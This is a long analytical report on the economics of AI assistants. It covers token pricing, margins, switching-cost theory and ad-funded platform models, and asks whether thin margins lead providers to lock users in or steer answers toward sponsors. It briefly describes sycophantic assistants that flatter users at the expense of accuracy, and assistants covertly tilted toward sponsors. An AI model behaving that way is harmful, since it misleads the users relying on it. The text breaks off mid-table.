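# Thin margins on AI services and the pressure to lock in, advertise to and persuade users

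## How AI services earn money, and the claim to be tested

AI services are programs, built on large language models, that answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks on request. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their providers sell access to the models and pay for the computers that run them. Prices for access have fallen fast, while spending on computing has grown. This report tests the claim that thin margins push providers to make it harder for users to leave, to sell advertising and to build persuasive features, and that users get worse help as a result. The test requires some basic accounting and a few terms from economics.

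### What providers sell

Software developers and businesses mostly buy metered access. Their programs send text to the provider's model over the internet, and the provider bills by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. OpenAI charges one rate for the tokens a customer sends, a lower rate for input it has already processed and stored, and a higher rate for the tokens the model writes. Output costs more because a model can process a prompt all at once but must write its answer one token at a time. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of a one-hour coding session with the model Claude Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 tokens of input and 15,000 of output. The input costs 20 cents at $4 per million tokens, the output costs 30 cents at $20 per million, and an 8-cent charge for running time brings the bill to 58 cents.

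*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that buyers can neither store tokens nor resell them, so no second-hand market limits what a provider charges. Tokens also differ greatly in quality and price. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, shows a million input tokens at $10 for GPT-6 Astra and 10 cents for the much smaller GPT-6 Luna.

Large customers often negotiate their own terms. Roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that paid by usage, and much of it carried no long-term commitment (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The company has been trying to move such customers to multi-year contracts that offer cheaper tokens in return for a minimum spend.

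Most individuals either subscribe or use a free version. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) listed OpenAI's American plans, from a free tier through Go at $8 a month and Plus at $20 to Pro at $200. More expensive plans offer stronger models and higher limits. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, those limits cover messages, file uploads and memory, the information about a user that an assistant stores and reuses across conversations.

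A subscriber pays the same fee however much they use the service, while the provider's costs rise with every request. Light users therefore subsidize heavy ones. Free users pay nothing, though some may subscribe later, and their requests also add to the provider's computing costs.

### What a request costs, and what a margin leaves out

The inference cost of a request is the computing cost of running a trained model to answer it. It depends on specialized chips, how fast they can move data in and out of memory, and electricity. Much of the work is reading the model's parameters (the numbers fixed by training) from memory, and one reading can serve many users' requests. Processing more requests together therefore lowers the cost per token, up to the limits of the hardware, but each user's text arrives more slowly. Erdil (2025) modelled this trade-off in *Inference economics of language models*.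 Anthropic's prices show a similar trade-off, with half the standard rates for jobs that can wait and double the rates for a mode that writes up to two and a half times faster.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Operating profit is what remains after the company has also paid for research, training, marketing and administration, including staff. A business can have a healthy gross margin and a large operating loss at the same time. In *How to think about AI company finances*, Lee (2026) gives the example of a coffee shop that sells cups for $4, spends $2 a cup on beans and pays $6,000 a month in rent. Its gross margin is 50% from the first day, but it sells only 250 cups in the first month and loses $5,500. It needs to sell 3,000 cups a month to break even. If the owner keeps opening new shops, total losses can grow for years even though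 every established shop makes money.

This pattern differs from selling at a loss. Lee's counterexample is MoviePass, an American cinema subscription, which took $121 million from subscribers in the first half of 2018 and paid $313 million for their tickets, so each additional active customer increased its losses. A company with a positive gross margin can hope to grow out of its losses if its fixed costs do not grow as quickly.

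Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in revenue and spent about $4 billion on inference while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August to December 2025. That gives a gross margin of around 30%, which staff, marketing and administration used up. These figures exclude research and development, on which OpenAI had spent around $5 billion in the four months before GPT-5 came out.

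Reported gross margins also depend on how a company classifies the cost of serving free users. Sevilla and colleagues estimate this cost at 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending, and suspect that the company counted it as marketing in the first half of 2025. If half of that $4 billion went to free users and was counted as marketing instead, the gross margin would rise from about 30% to about two thirds, with no change in operating profit.

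Providers reserve much of their computing capacity years ahead, so much of the cost of inference does not fall when use does. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that about 70% by value of the large computing contracts in Anthropic's stock-market filing are non-cancellable. If demand disappoints, the provider still owes the money, so it has a reason to accept almost any price above the small extra cost of running the machines. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, despite $17 billion of quarterly revenue.

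### Five terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commoditization | The process by which rival products become interchangeable to buyers, so that price decides between them | A baker buys whichever sack of plain flour costs least | A company sends routine summaries to whichever model is cheapest that week |
| Switching cost | What a user loses in money, time, data or convenience by moving to a rival | Changing banks means redirecting a salary and every standing payment | A new assistant lacks the preferences and project notes that the old one had stored |
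| Lock-in | The state in which switching costs keep a user with a provider whose offer is worse than a rival's | A saver stays in a low-interest account because moving is a nuisance | A firm keeps a weaker model because its staff would have to rewrite and retest hundreds of prompts |
| Multi-homing | Using several rival services side by side | A shopper carries loyalty cards for two supermarkets | A programmer writes code with Claude and looks things up with Gemini |
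| User-aligned assistance | Help that serves the user's own considered interests rather than those of the provider or an advertiser | A mechanic tells a customer that the old tyres will last another year | An assistant mentions a free tax-filing service although a sponsor sells a paid one |

Switching costs alone do not amount to lock-in. Someone who stays with the best assistant on the market is not locked in, even if leaving would be tedious, though the provider may be tempted to raise its price later. Using more than one assistant, known as multi-homing, makes switching easier because the user already has a second account, but a barrier remains if nearly all of their history is with one provider.

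In the last definition, people's "considered" interests are those they would endorse after thinking carefully with the relevant facts. An answer can please its reader without serving those interests. For example, a sycophantic assistant tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Satisfaction scores and time spent with an assistant are therefore weak measures of how well it serves people.

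### The claim in four links

1. Models become interchangeable, and competition pushes prices down toward the cost of serving requests.
2. The margin that is left does not cover fixed costs such as training, research staff and computing commitments.
3. Providers respond by raising switching costs, by selling users' attention to advertisers, or by selling influence over what the assistant recommends.
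4. Those responses make the assistant serve its user less well.

The claim holds only if all four links hold. Someone who gives each link a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain a probability of only about 0.41. Even if an early link failed, users might not be safe, because a very profitable provider could also sell influence over its answers, and that would still harm them. But thin margins would no longer explain the harm, and there would be no reason to expect higher margins to protect users.

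Price lists and records of what customers pay make falling prices easy to document. Falling prices alone don't establish the first link, because costs may have fallen just as fast and left the margin intact. Average prices can also fall without any provider cutting a price, if customers move to smaller models. Better evidence would pair prices with costs and show whether buyers leave when an equally good model appears for less. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, compares tokens to salt and wheat, but the comparison may fit some uses much better than others. Models could be interchangeable for summarizing email but differ widely in how well they handle difficult research.

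Company accounts and stock-market filings provide evidence on whether margins cover fixed costs. It is harder to tell how much of the fixed cost a provider could avoid. In principle, it could stop training new models and keep selling the current one. Sevilla and colleagues compare leading models to infrastructure that loses its value quickly, because rivals overtake them within months. If that is right, a provider that stops training will soon have little left to sell, so training is closer to a recurring expense than to an optional investment. The relevant test is whether each model earns back its development cost before something better replaces it.

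The hardest part of the claim to establish is probably that thin margins cause providers to change their products, since providers could instead raise prices, cut research, find new investors or serve requests more cheaply. Sevilla and colleagues list advertising among OpenAI's possible routes to profit, and learning techniques that would make switching harder as a possible way for a provider to keep customers. They also list business sales and specialization, which need not hurt anyone. So if a loss-making company introduces advertising, that alone does not show that its losses were the cause. Useful evidence would include the timing of product changes, internal documents that give reasons, and comparisons between providers with different margins. If highly profitable providers adopt the same features just as readily, thin margins explain little of the change.

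Researchers can test fairly directly whether the assistant gets worse by randomly assigning people to an assistant with or without instructions to favour a sponsor, then comparing what they buy, what they pay and whether they notice. This measures steering, which means tilting an answer or recommendation toward what earns money for the provider or a sponsor. The results would not automatically apply to a labelled advertisement beneath an unchanged answer. Memory needs a different comparison, because a feature that makes leaving harder may also make the answers better. Researchers have to weigh the benefit of stored information against what users lose by leaving it behind, and ask whether users could have had the benefit with portability, the ability to take their data to another provider in usable form.

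### Three rival accounts

- **Investment in later lock-in.** Providers accept thin margins now because they expect to hold on to their customers and charge them more later. Expected lock-in then causes the thin margins, which reverses the order of the claim.
- **Users who pay nothing.** Advertising comes from the large number of people who use assistants without paying. A provider would want to earn something from them whatever its margin on paying customers.
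- **Competition as protection.** A provider that mistreats its users loses them to rivals. Harmful features would then be rare or short-lived, even in a market with thin margins.

These accounts can overlap, though their predictions differ somewhat. A company could keep prices low to win future customers while showing advertisements to its free users. If thin margins are an investment, new customers should get better terms than established ones, and investors should tolerate losses for a long time. Uber's investors did, as the ride-hailing company ran up a deficit of $32.5 billion before its first profitable year in 2023, according to Sevilla and colleagues.

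If companies advertise because some users don't pay, ads should stay out of paid plans, and profitable providers should run them too. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, presenting ads as a way to keep ChatGPT free or cheap. But it also puts ads in its $8 Go plan, so the explanation has to cover users who pay little as well as those who pay nothing.

If competition protects users, they should leave when a provider makes its product worse. To do so, they need a better alternative, and switching must not be too difficult or expensive. They also need to notice the change, because someone who cannot tell that a sponsor shaped a recommendation has no reason to leave over it.

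## What economic theory says about switching costs

Switching costs give a provider some power over the people who already use its service. They also make new users more valuable, because each one is a future source of profit. Since the 1980s economists have modelled how these two effects shape prices, mostly for markets such as banking, telephones and groceries. The simplest of their models shows how a provider can accept thin margins early in order to profit from locked-in users later.

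Much of the early theory came from the economist Paul Klemperer. His *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) starts with products that are identical until someone buys one. After that they differ for the buyer, because switching would mean learning a new product, going through the trouble of a transfer, or giving up a reward for repeat purchases. Sellers may then be able to charge as much as a cartel would, but the prospect of those profits makes them compete hard for customers early on.

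### A two-period example

*Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field by Farrell and Klemperer (2006), begins with two firms, one user and two periods. Suppose serving the user costs either firm 10 per period, and changing firms costs the user 4. The firms cannot promise in period one what they will charge in period two. The user values the service at well over 14 in each period, and money is worth the same in both periods.

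Suppose the user chose firm A in period one. In period two, firm B would sell at its cost of 10, but the user would also bear the switching cost of 4, so moving would cost 14 in total. Firm A can therefore charge just under 14, keep the user and earn a profit of 4. Both firms anticipate this profit in period one, so each is willing to lose up to 4 to win the user, and competition drives the price down to 6. The user pays 6 and then 14, or 20 in total, which is what they would have paid without switching costs.

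The same steps work for other switching costs:

| Switching cost | Price in period one | Price in period two | Total paid | Gross margin in period one | Gross margin in period two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 20 | −67% | 29% |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 20 | −150% | 38% |

The firm accepts a loss on every user in period one because it expects to lock users in, and the more lock-in it expects, the more it is willing to lose. Someone who saw only the accounts for period one might reverse cause and effect, and predict that the losses will push the firm to lock users in. Farrell and Klemperer warn against judging such markets one transaction at a time. A firm can price below cost without trying to destroy a rival, and can price far above cost without making unusual profits over the customer's lifetime.

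The two directions of causation lead to different predictions. If a new law made switching free, the introductory price in the example would rise from 6 to 10 and the later price would fall from 14 to 10. But if early margins were thin only because the products were interchangeable, easier switching should leave introductory prices roughly unchanged.

In the example, neither firm gains from higher switching costs before period one, because competition would make them pass the later profit back to the user. Once firm A has its user, it would gain 2 by raising the switching cost from 4 to 6. That gain is the same whatever the firm's overall margin, so a thin margin does not by itself create the incentive to raise switching costs.

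A shortage of cash can change a firm's prices, though. A firm has to choose between "harvesting" its existing customers with high prices and "investing" in new ones with low prices, and a firm that badly needs money now will put less weight on the future. If it values next period's profit at only half of today's, it will give up only 2 to win a user who brings in 4 later. The introductory price in the example is then 8 and the total is 22. Farrell and Klemperer describe a 1996 study by Chevalier and Scharfstein, who found that the American supermarket chains with the tightest finances raised their prices relative to other chains during recessions. Later work by Campello and Fluck found that such effects were larger in industries with higher switching costs. This is probably the best support in the older literature for the idea that financial pressure leads firms to squeeze their customers.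 However, it concerns firms that struggled to raise money, and a company with thin margins but patient investors may not face that pressure.

### Relaxing the assumptions

In the basic example, users who do not look ahead do just as well as anyone else, because they pick the cheapest offer and competition has already pushed that offer down to 6. Foresight matters once the firms differ. Suppose B's cost will rise to 12 in period two while A's stays at 10. A could then charge a locked-in user 16, but B only 14. B expects to earn 2 later, so it will cut its price to as little as 8 in period one. A short-sighted user takes A's offer at just under 8 and ends up paying about 24. A user who looks ahead knows that A will be more expensive later, and chooses A only if it charges 6 now, for a total of 22.

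Buyers' foresight can also weaken competition. In a second 1987 paper, *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, Klemperer studied two firms with somewhat different products. The firm that wins more customers early will charge more later. Buyers who understand this are less tempted by an early price cut, so firms have less reason to offer one.

The early discount may also fail to reach users. With a switching cost of 12, the introductory price in the example would have to be −2, and a firm that paid people to sign up would attract many who never came back. Farrell and Klemperer point out that firms may spend their expected profits on marketing instead. Users then pay the high later price without getting the full early discount, although the firms are no richer. This could well apply to free AI accounts, whose price is already zero.

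Customers also choose how much to use. A low early price encourages too much use and a high later price encourages too little, so some value is lost even if average prices stay competitive. Gabrielsen and Vagstad (2002) show in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs and Non-Linear Pricing* that firms can avoid this loss by charging a fixed fee plus a price for each unit used. Switching costs then affect only how firms and customers divide the gains. The result might carry over to AI plans that combine a subscription with metered use, but it takes the quality of the service as given.

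The example changes most when firms can cut quality. Farrell and Klemperer note that a firm can exploit locked-in customers with poor quality as well as with high prices. Suppose both firms promise to charge 10 in period two but cannot make a binding promise about quality. The user will tolerate a loss of quality worth up to 4 before leaving, and a cut of this size saves the firm only 1. The firm makes the cut and earns 1, so it can offer a discount of only 1 in period one. The user pays 9 and then 10, and loses 4 in quality, which leaves them as badly off as if they had paid 23 for full quality. Without the price promise, they would have paid 20. Farrell and Shapiro made the general point in 1989 that if a firm is going to exploit its customers anyway, a partial contract can push it into a more wasteful way of doing so.

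A subscription to an AI assistant looks a lot like this case. The monthly fee is public and easy to compare, but how careful or impartial the answers will be next year is much harder to specify in a contract. If a provider takes advantage of lock-in by giving users worse answers, the harm will not appear in any price comparison, and it may be far larger than the provider's gain.

Real services also gain new users all the time. Farrell and Klemperer describe a market that new firms can enter freely, where new and existing users in effect pay different prices. Suppose that a unit of profit from a user next period is worth 0.75 today, after allowing for interest and the chance that the user will have left. With the same costs as before, new users pay 7 and existing users pay 11. A firm loses 3 on each new user, then earns 1 in every later period that the user stays. When the user joins, those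 expected later profits are worth exactly 3, which offsets the initial loss.

Existing users pay 11 here rather than 14 because a rival can afford to cover their switching cost. In the two-period example, the rival had no reason to cover it because there was no third period in which to earn the money back. When the market continues, a rival can offer 7 to anyone willing to move, so an incumbent that charged more than 11 would lose its users.

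Offers that reward people for switching are common. Farrell and Klemperer mention telephone companies that paid customers to change carrier, credit card issuers with low rates on transferred balances, and economics departments that pay more to professors they hire from elsewhere. They also describe a 1997 model by Chen in which users have different switching costs. Each firm charges its own customers more than it charges its rival's, and the users with the lowest switching costs move. Profits are lower than if each firm had to charge everyone the same price, but higher than in a market without switching costs. Users may nevertheless be worse off, because some go to the trouble of switching only to get a discount.

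A firm that must charge everyone the same price has to compromise between a high price that profits from locked-in users and a low price that attracts new ones. Beggs and Klemperer (1992), in *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, analyzed two such firms, with new buyers arriving in every period, and found that prices and profits were both higher than without switching costs. The larger firm has more locked-in customers, so it charges more and gradually loses market share. Its rival anticipates this and has less reason to compete for every customer, because a larger competitor prices less aggressively. In the same model, prices are lower when the market grows faster, because new buyers then matter more. Thin margins during a boom could therefore widen as growth slows, even if the product and the number of competitors stay the same.

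### When switching costs lower prices

Many economists concluded from this work that switching costs usually make markets less competitive. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi dispute this in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (2006). They point out that Beggs and Klemperer assumed infinite switching costs, so nobody ever changed supplier. In Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi's model, firms sell different products and each buyer's tastes vary between purchases, so even a loyal customer sometimes leaves. The market has no final period, and firms weigh future profits against present ones.

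They could not solve the model with algebra, so they computed prices for many settings. As the switching cost grew from zero, the average price first fell and then rose. In their main illustration, each unit cost 0.5 to make, and the average price rose above its original level only when the switching cost exceeded 4. With a switching cost of 3, customers stayed loyal 77% of the time and still paid less on average than they would have without a switching cost.

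Dubé and colleagues studied purchases of refrigerated orange juice and margarine to see whether real switching costs fall in this range. They estimated switching costs at 15% to 60% of the purchase price. In their simulations, prices were lower with switching costs of this size than with none, and stayed lower even when the researchers multiplied the estimates several times. In the version published in 2009, also titled *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, simulated prices were up to 18% lower.

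Small switching costs can lower average prices, while large ones raise them, because firms balance charging loyal customers more (harvesting) against cutting prices to win customers who will be valuable later (investing). When two equally popular firms face a small switching cost, the one with the loyal customer can charge slightly more, while its rival has to charge slightly less. Each makes the sale about half the time, so these two changes roughly cancel out in the average price. But the switching cost also makes winning a customer more valuable, so both firms lower their prices. When the switching cost is large, the loyal customer rarely leaves and mostly pays the higher of the two prices, so harvesting outweighs investing. When Dubé and colleagues simulated firms that cared only about current profit, and so had no reason to invest, switching costs always raised prices.

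Luís Cabral reached a similar result with a 2012 model. *Who Pays for Switching Costs?* points out that both his model and the one by Dubé and colleagues let firms charge loyal customers a different price from everyone else. A firm can then compete fiercely for its rival's customers without giving up profit from its own customers.

The result is less reassuring if AI models become interchangeable, as the first link of the claim says they do. Dubé and colleagues also solved their model for identical products. Without switching costs, competition then pushes the price down to cost, leaving no margin for further competition to remove. With switching costs, a firm can charge a loyal customer more than cost, by the same formula that gave 11 in the example above. In a market for near-identical products, a provider's only dependable source of margin may therefore be users who find it hard to leave.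 This gives the claim some theoretical support, although the margin again comes from the switching cost.

Other models suggest that switching costs have different effects in the short and long run. *Re-examining the Effects of Switching Costs* (Rhodes, 2013) found that they are more likely to raise prices in the short run. According to the published version, they tend to make markets more competitive in the long run unless consumers are much more patient than firms. *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* (Fabra and Garcia) also found that switching costs do harm in the short run, especially when one firm is much larger than the other, but are beneficial in the long run as the firms become more equal. It concludes that switching costs should worry policymakers only in concentrated markets.

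In at least one real market, prices fell when switching became easier. American businesses with toll-free 800 numbers once had to give up their number if they changed telephone company, until a new rule let them keep it. Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, found that AT&T and MCI cut their prices in response, and cut them most on large contracts, where customers were probably more locked in. This may differ from the orange juice results because losing a well-known business number was very costly, while trying another brand of juice is not. A company that has built its software around one AI model may be more like the toll-free customer, and a casual user who asks for recipes more like the juice buyer.

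### Charges that buyers overlook

The firms discussed so far sell something whose price and quality users can see, at least by the time they pay. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) analyzes markets in which some buyers ignore part of the cost, such as printer ink or bank charges, when they choose a seller. It cites a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

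Gabaix and Laibson illustrate the problem with hotels. A room costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests also spend $20 on extras such as parking and telephone calls, which cost Hilton nothing and which guests do not think about when they book. Competition pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80. A rival called Transparent could charge $100 with free extras and tell everyone about Hilton's charges. But a guest who hears the warning can book at Hilton and avoid the extras, for instance by bringing a mobile phone. Even counting $10 for the inconvenience, the Hilton room costs that guest only $90, so Transparent would pay for the campaign and gain no customers, a result Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing."

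A hotel that charges $20 for extras can sell them only to naive guests, but at $10 it can sell them to everybody. The $20 charge brings in more if more than half of guests are naive. If 80% are, a competitive hotel advertises the room at $84. Naive guests pay $104, and informed guests pay the equivalent of $94. Hotels make no extra profit overall, because competition forces them to pass the income from extras on to guests through cheaper rooms. As in the two-period example, the advertised price looks unprofitable because the firm expects to earn more from the customer later.

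The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that competition would remove charges of this kind, since an honest firm could advertise its lower total price. Gabaix and Laibson accept that hidden charges are wasteful, but show that such advertising can fail to remove them even when it is free and there are many competitors. They cite evidence that buyers learn over time, with bank customers paying fewer extra charges the longer they have had their accounts. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges.

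Users may be slower to learn about a sponsor's influence on an AI assistant than about a hotel's parking charge, which appears on the bill. But the economic model also requires that informed users can easily avoid what is hidden, for example by checking a recommendation elsewhere. If they can't, an honest rival has a better chance of winning them over. Advertising raises further economic questions because a third party supplies the money.

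### Doctorow's account of platform decline

In *Tiktok's enshittification* (2023), the writer and activist Cory Doctorow gives a better-known account of why online services get worse. He says platforms first treat their users well, then exploit them to benefit business customers, then exploit the business customers too, and finally die. He calls this process "enshittification."

Amazon is Doctorow's main example. It sold goods below cost for years and ran a useful search engine. Customers paid in advance for a year's delivery and bought e-books that they would lose if they left. Sellers followed the customers, and Amazon gave them generous terms at first. By the time of the essay, Doctorow writes, sellers were paying Amazon more than 45% of the sale price in fees, and half of the first five screens of results for "cat bed" were advertisements. Facebook followed a similar course, but its users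 found it hard to leave because their friends were there.

The early part of this story closely matches the two-period example, in which firms lose money at first and charge high prices once people are locked in. Doctorow also recognizes a limit like the price of 14, writing that even the most locked-in user has a breaking point and that blocking compatible services lets a platform push users further before they leave. His emphasis on worse search results and more advertising fits the version in which firms cut quality.

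The models support other parts of the account less well. Users did receive the cheap goods that Doctorow treats as bait. In the basic example, the early bargain fully offsets the later charge, so whether users lost out depends on both. They are worse off if a cut in quality harms them by more than it saves the firm, or if the firm spends its expected profits on marketing. People who join after the bargain ends may also lose.

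The models also don't predict that platforms will die, because a firm that cares about future profit stops just short of driving its users away. Doctorow argues that managers and shareholders chase quick returns, which in the models corresponds to a firm that gives future profit little weight. That is plausible, but it makes decline depend on how a company is run, which is hard to reconcile with his description of the process as seemingly inevitable. He also chose his cases because they got worse. Showing that decline is typical would require looking at platforms that had the same opportunities and counting how many stayed good.

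In an interview with WNYC Studios' *Enshittification Part 1*, Doctorow blames companies that aren't disciplined by regulation or competition. The two-period example suggests that more competitors would not be enough. Adding a third or a tenth firm leaves the later price at 14, because customers face the same switching cost whichever rival they move to. Making it easier to leave lowers the price directly, and Doctorow favours that too.

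In his account, thin margins contribute little to the decline. Amazon could afford its early losses because investors covered them, and it squeezed its sellers once they had nowhere else to go. If AI companies follow the same path, their assistants would get worse once users found it hard to leave, even if margins had improved by then. AI companies may find it harder to keep users than Facebook did, since a person can change assistants without persuading friends to move.

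## What economic theory says about advertising-funded assistants

An assistant that carries advertising has two kinds of customer, users and advertisers, and their interests may conflict. Google's founders described this conflict in the paper that introduced their search engine, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998). They reported that one of their top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. A search company that sold phone advertisements would have had trouble defending that result to its advertisers. Brin and Page expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers."

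Brin and Page thought users would probably tolerate a search engine that gave friendly companies a small boost, because even experts find search results hard to judge. More blatant bias had caused an uproar when the search company OpenText reportedly sold places at the top of its results, and OpenText did not last as a search engine. Brin and Page also saw that advertising could give a company a reason to leave its results poor. One major search engine failed to return an airline's home page when someone typed the airline's name, and the airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search. With better results, the airline would not have needed the advertisement.

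Google's advertising revenue exceeded $260 billion in 2024, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). How much a provider designs its service to favour advertisers depends on what it would lose by favouring them. Economists have modelled this trade-off for newspapers and television, and more recently for AI assistants.

### Two groups of customers

Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, call a market two-sided if the volume of business depends on how a platform divides its charges between two groups, as well as on the total. With a sales tax, by contrast, it doesn't matter whether the shop or the customer owes the tax, because the price in the shop adjusts. Readers and advertisers can't adjust like this, since a reader has no practical way to bill an advertiser for a minute of attention. A newspaper that raised its cover price and cut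 its advertising rates to match would therefore lose readers.

*Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2002) lists businesses that charge one group little or nothing and earn their money from another. Newspapers, free television channels and web portals do this with their audiences and charge advertisers. Console makers attract players and collect royalties from game developers, while makers of PC operating systems attract developers and earn their money from users. Even a monopolist has to decide how to divide its charges between the two groups. Offering a free assistant with advertisements is therefore an ordinary way to price a two-sided service, and weak evidence that the provider's margins are thin.

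### How much advertising a provider shows

Anderson and Coate's *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (2005) treats advertisements as a nuisance to viewers. In its model, two television stations offer different kinds of programme, and viewers choose between them based on their tastes and the number of advertisements. A station that adds an advertisement earns more from each viewer but loses some viewers to its rival. It loses more viewers when the programmes are more alike, so stations run fewer advertisements. If the programmes are perfect substitutes, competition drives advertising and revenue to zero.

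A single owner of both stations shows more advertisements than separate owners would, as long as it keeps both running, because viewers who change channel are still watching one of its stations. Anderson and Coate quote trade analysts who saw something similar in American radio, where the biggest change under a new owner seemed to be one more commercial break an hour.

This result counts against the idea that interchangeable AI models lead to more advertising. If people saw two assistants as identical and could switch freely, they would choose the one with fewer advertisements. In the model, the same competition between identical stations would leave them without the revenue to pay for programmes, so two competing stations never choose the same kind of programme. Providers of near-identical assistants would have a similar reason to make theirs different, or to make leaving harder.

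In the basic model, stations earn money only from advertising, whereas an assistant may also earn a margin on subscriptions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has 100 users and loses 10 of them for every dollar of advertising it shows per user. If it earns a subscription margin of *m* dollars and advertising revenue of *a* dollars per user, its profit is (*m* + *a*)(100 − 10*a*).

At the margin, another dollar of advertising per user brings in 100 − 10a, one dollar from each remaining user. It also costs 10(m + a), the income from the ten users who leave. Profit is highest when these are equal, at a = 5 − m/2. With a margin of $4, the provider shows $3 of advertising per user. If the margin falls to zero, it shows $5, because it loses less income from each user who leaves.

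| Situation | Margin per user | Users lost per $1 of advertising | Best ad load | Users kept | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy margin | $4 | 10 | $3 | 70 | $490 |
| No margin | $0 | 10 | $5 | 50 | $250 |
| No margin, users twice as quick to leave | $0 | 20 | $2.50 | 50 | $125 |
| No margin, users half as quick to leave | $0 | 5 | $10 | 50 | $500 |
| Healthy margin, users half as quick to leave | $4 | 5 | $8 | 60 | $720 |
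| Free users who cost $2 each to serve | −$2 | 10 | $6 | 40 | $160 |

The first two rows support the claim that thin margins encourage advertising. With a $4 margin, the provider would earn $400 without advertising, so advertising adds only $90. With no margin, it adds $250. If an advertising business cost $200 to start, only the provider without a margin would set one up.

But competition that removes the margin may also make users quicker to leave. If they become twice as quick, the best ad load is $2.50, less than it was with the healthy margin. In this example, users have to become at least two thirds quicker to leave to cancel the effect of losing the margin. Whether competition increases or reduces advertising therefore depends on how readily people switch.

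Lock-in makes advertising more attractive at any margin, just as it let the firm in the earlier two-period example raise its price. When users are half as quick to leave, a provider with a $4 margin shows $8 of advertising, more than a provider with no margin shows to users who can leave easily. Influence that users don't notice has the same effect as lock-in.

Lock-in may also make each advertisement more valuable. Anderson and Coate point out that a station controls access to its own viewers, so advertisers must pay its price to reach them. Similarly, an assistant controls advertisers' access to people who use no other assistant, whereas advertisers can reach someone who uses two through either one.

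### Advertising or a higher price

The example holds the subscription price fixed, but a provider that can change its price has another way to earn money. Suppose an advertisement brings in 3 cents but does the user 5 cents' worth of harm, by wasting time or making the answer less useful. The provider could remove it and charge 4 cents more, which would leave both the provider and the user a cent better off.

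Anderson and Coate apply the same reasoning to pay television. Viewers respond to the "full price," which is the subscription plus the nuisance of the advertisements. A station that can charge viewers will drop any advertisement that earns less than the nuisance it causes and raise the subscription instead. The argument holds however thin the station's margin is, because the full price need not rise and so the station need not lose viewers.

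In a market like this one, with a single plan and users who all dislike advertisements equally, a provider would keep such an advertisement only for one of two reasons. The first is that it may be unable to raise its price above zero. Rochet and Tirole note that very small payments may not justify the cost of a payment system, and that people worry about fraud when they hand over their details. If a charge of any size would drive away most free users, the provider can't replace the advertisement with a 4-cent fee.

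The other reason is that users may overlook part of the harm. If they notice only 2 of the 5 cents, they will pay only 2 cents more to have the advertisement removed, so the provider does better to keep it and earn 3 cents. Anderson and Coate exclude this case by assuming that viewers know how much advertising each station carries. Overlooked harm resembles the hidden charges in the previous section and is probably the more serious problem for assistants, since a sponsor's influence on a recommendation is harder to see than a banner beneath it.

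A zero price can also protect users. If advertisers pay enough, stations would like to pay people to watch. Anderson and Coate assume stations can't do this, so they compete by showing fewer advertisements, and each one that remains earns at least as much as the harm it does.

Fewer advertisements do not always leave viewers better off. In the same model, when stations start to charge and the choice of programmes stays the same, advertising falls but the full price rises. Without subscriptions, stations have to compete for viewers by limiting advertisements. Charging gives them a more profitable way to earn money from the same people. The number of advertisements is therefore a poor measure of how well a provider treats its users.

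### One provider with several plans

In *Monetizing Intelligence* (October 2026), Ji, Xu and Feng apply this kind of reasoning to AI assistants. They model a monopolist that offers several plans, each with its own answer quality, ad load and price. Users differ only in how much they value quality. The provider cannot observe this, so it has to design plans that lead users to sort themselves.

The main version of the model works as follows:

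- **Users.** Someone who values quality at θ, a number between 0 and 1, gets a benefit of θq(1 − δα) minus the price. Here q is the quality supplied and α is the ad load, from 0 to 1. At full load, advertising destroys a share δ of the quality.
- **Advertising revenue.** Each user brings in λqα + r(α − α²/2). The first part grows with quality, because a better assistant understands what the user wants and can match advertisements more closely. The second part comes from showing advertisements at all, and each addition is worth less than the last.
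- **Costs.** Supplying quality q costs q²/2 per user, so each improvement costs more than the one before.
- **Commitment.** The provider announces its plans and keeps to them.

Ji and colleagues assume that better answers make advertisements more valuable. They base this on statements by Google, Microsoft and OpenAI that the companies use the content of conversations to choose advertisements. The assumption is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect directly.

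If the provider can sell only subscriptions, it gives half of the users nothing useful, even though they would value the service. If it offered a decent cheap plan, some people would switch from the expensive ones, and the provider would lose more from them than it gained from new subscribers. Advertising gives the provider a reason to improve the cheap plan, because a better one brings in more advertising revenue.

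One of the paper's illustrations sets δ at 0.6, λ at 0.2 and r at 0.15. Its formulas then give these results:

| Users, ranked by how much they value quality | Subscriptions only | With advertising | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Nothing useful | Nothing useful, full ad load | None |
| 25% to 50% | Nothing useful | Some useful service, full ad load | Gain |
| 50% to 67% | Basic service without ads | Full ad load, mostly at a lower price | Gain |
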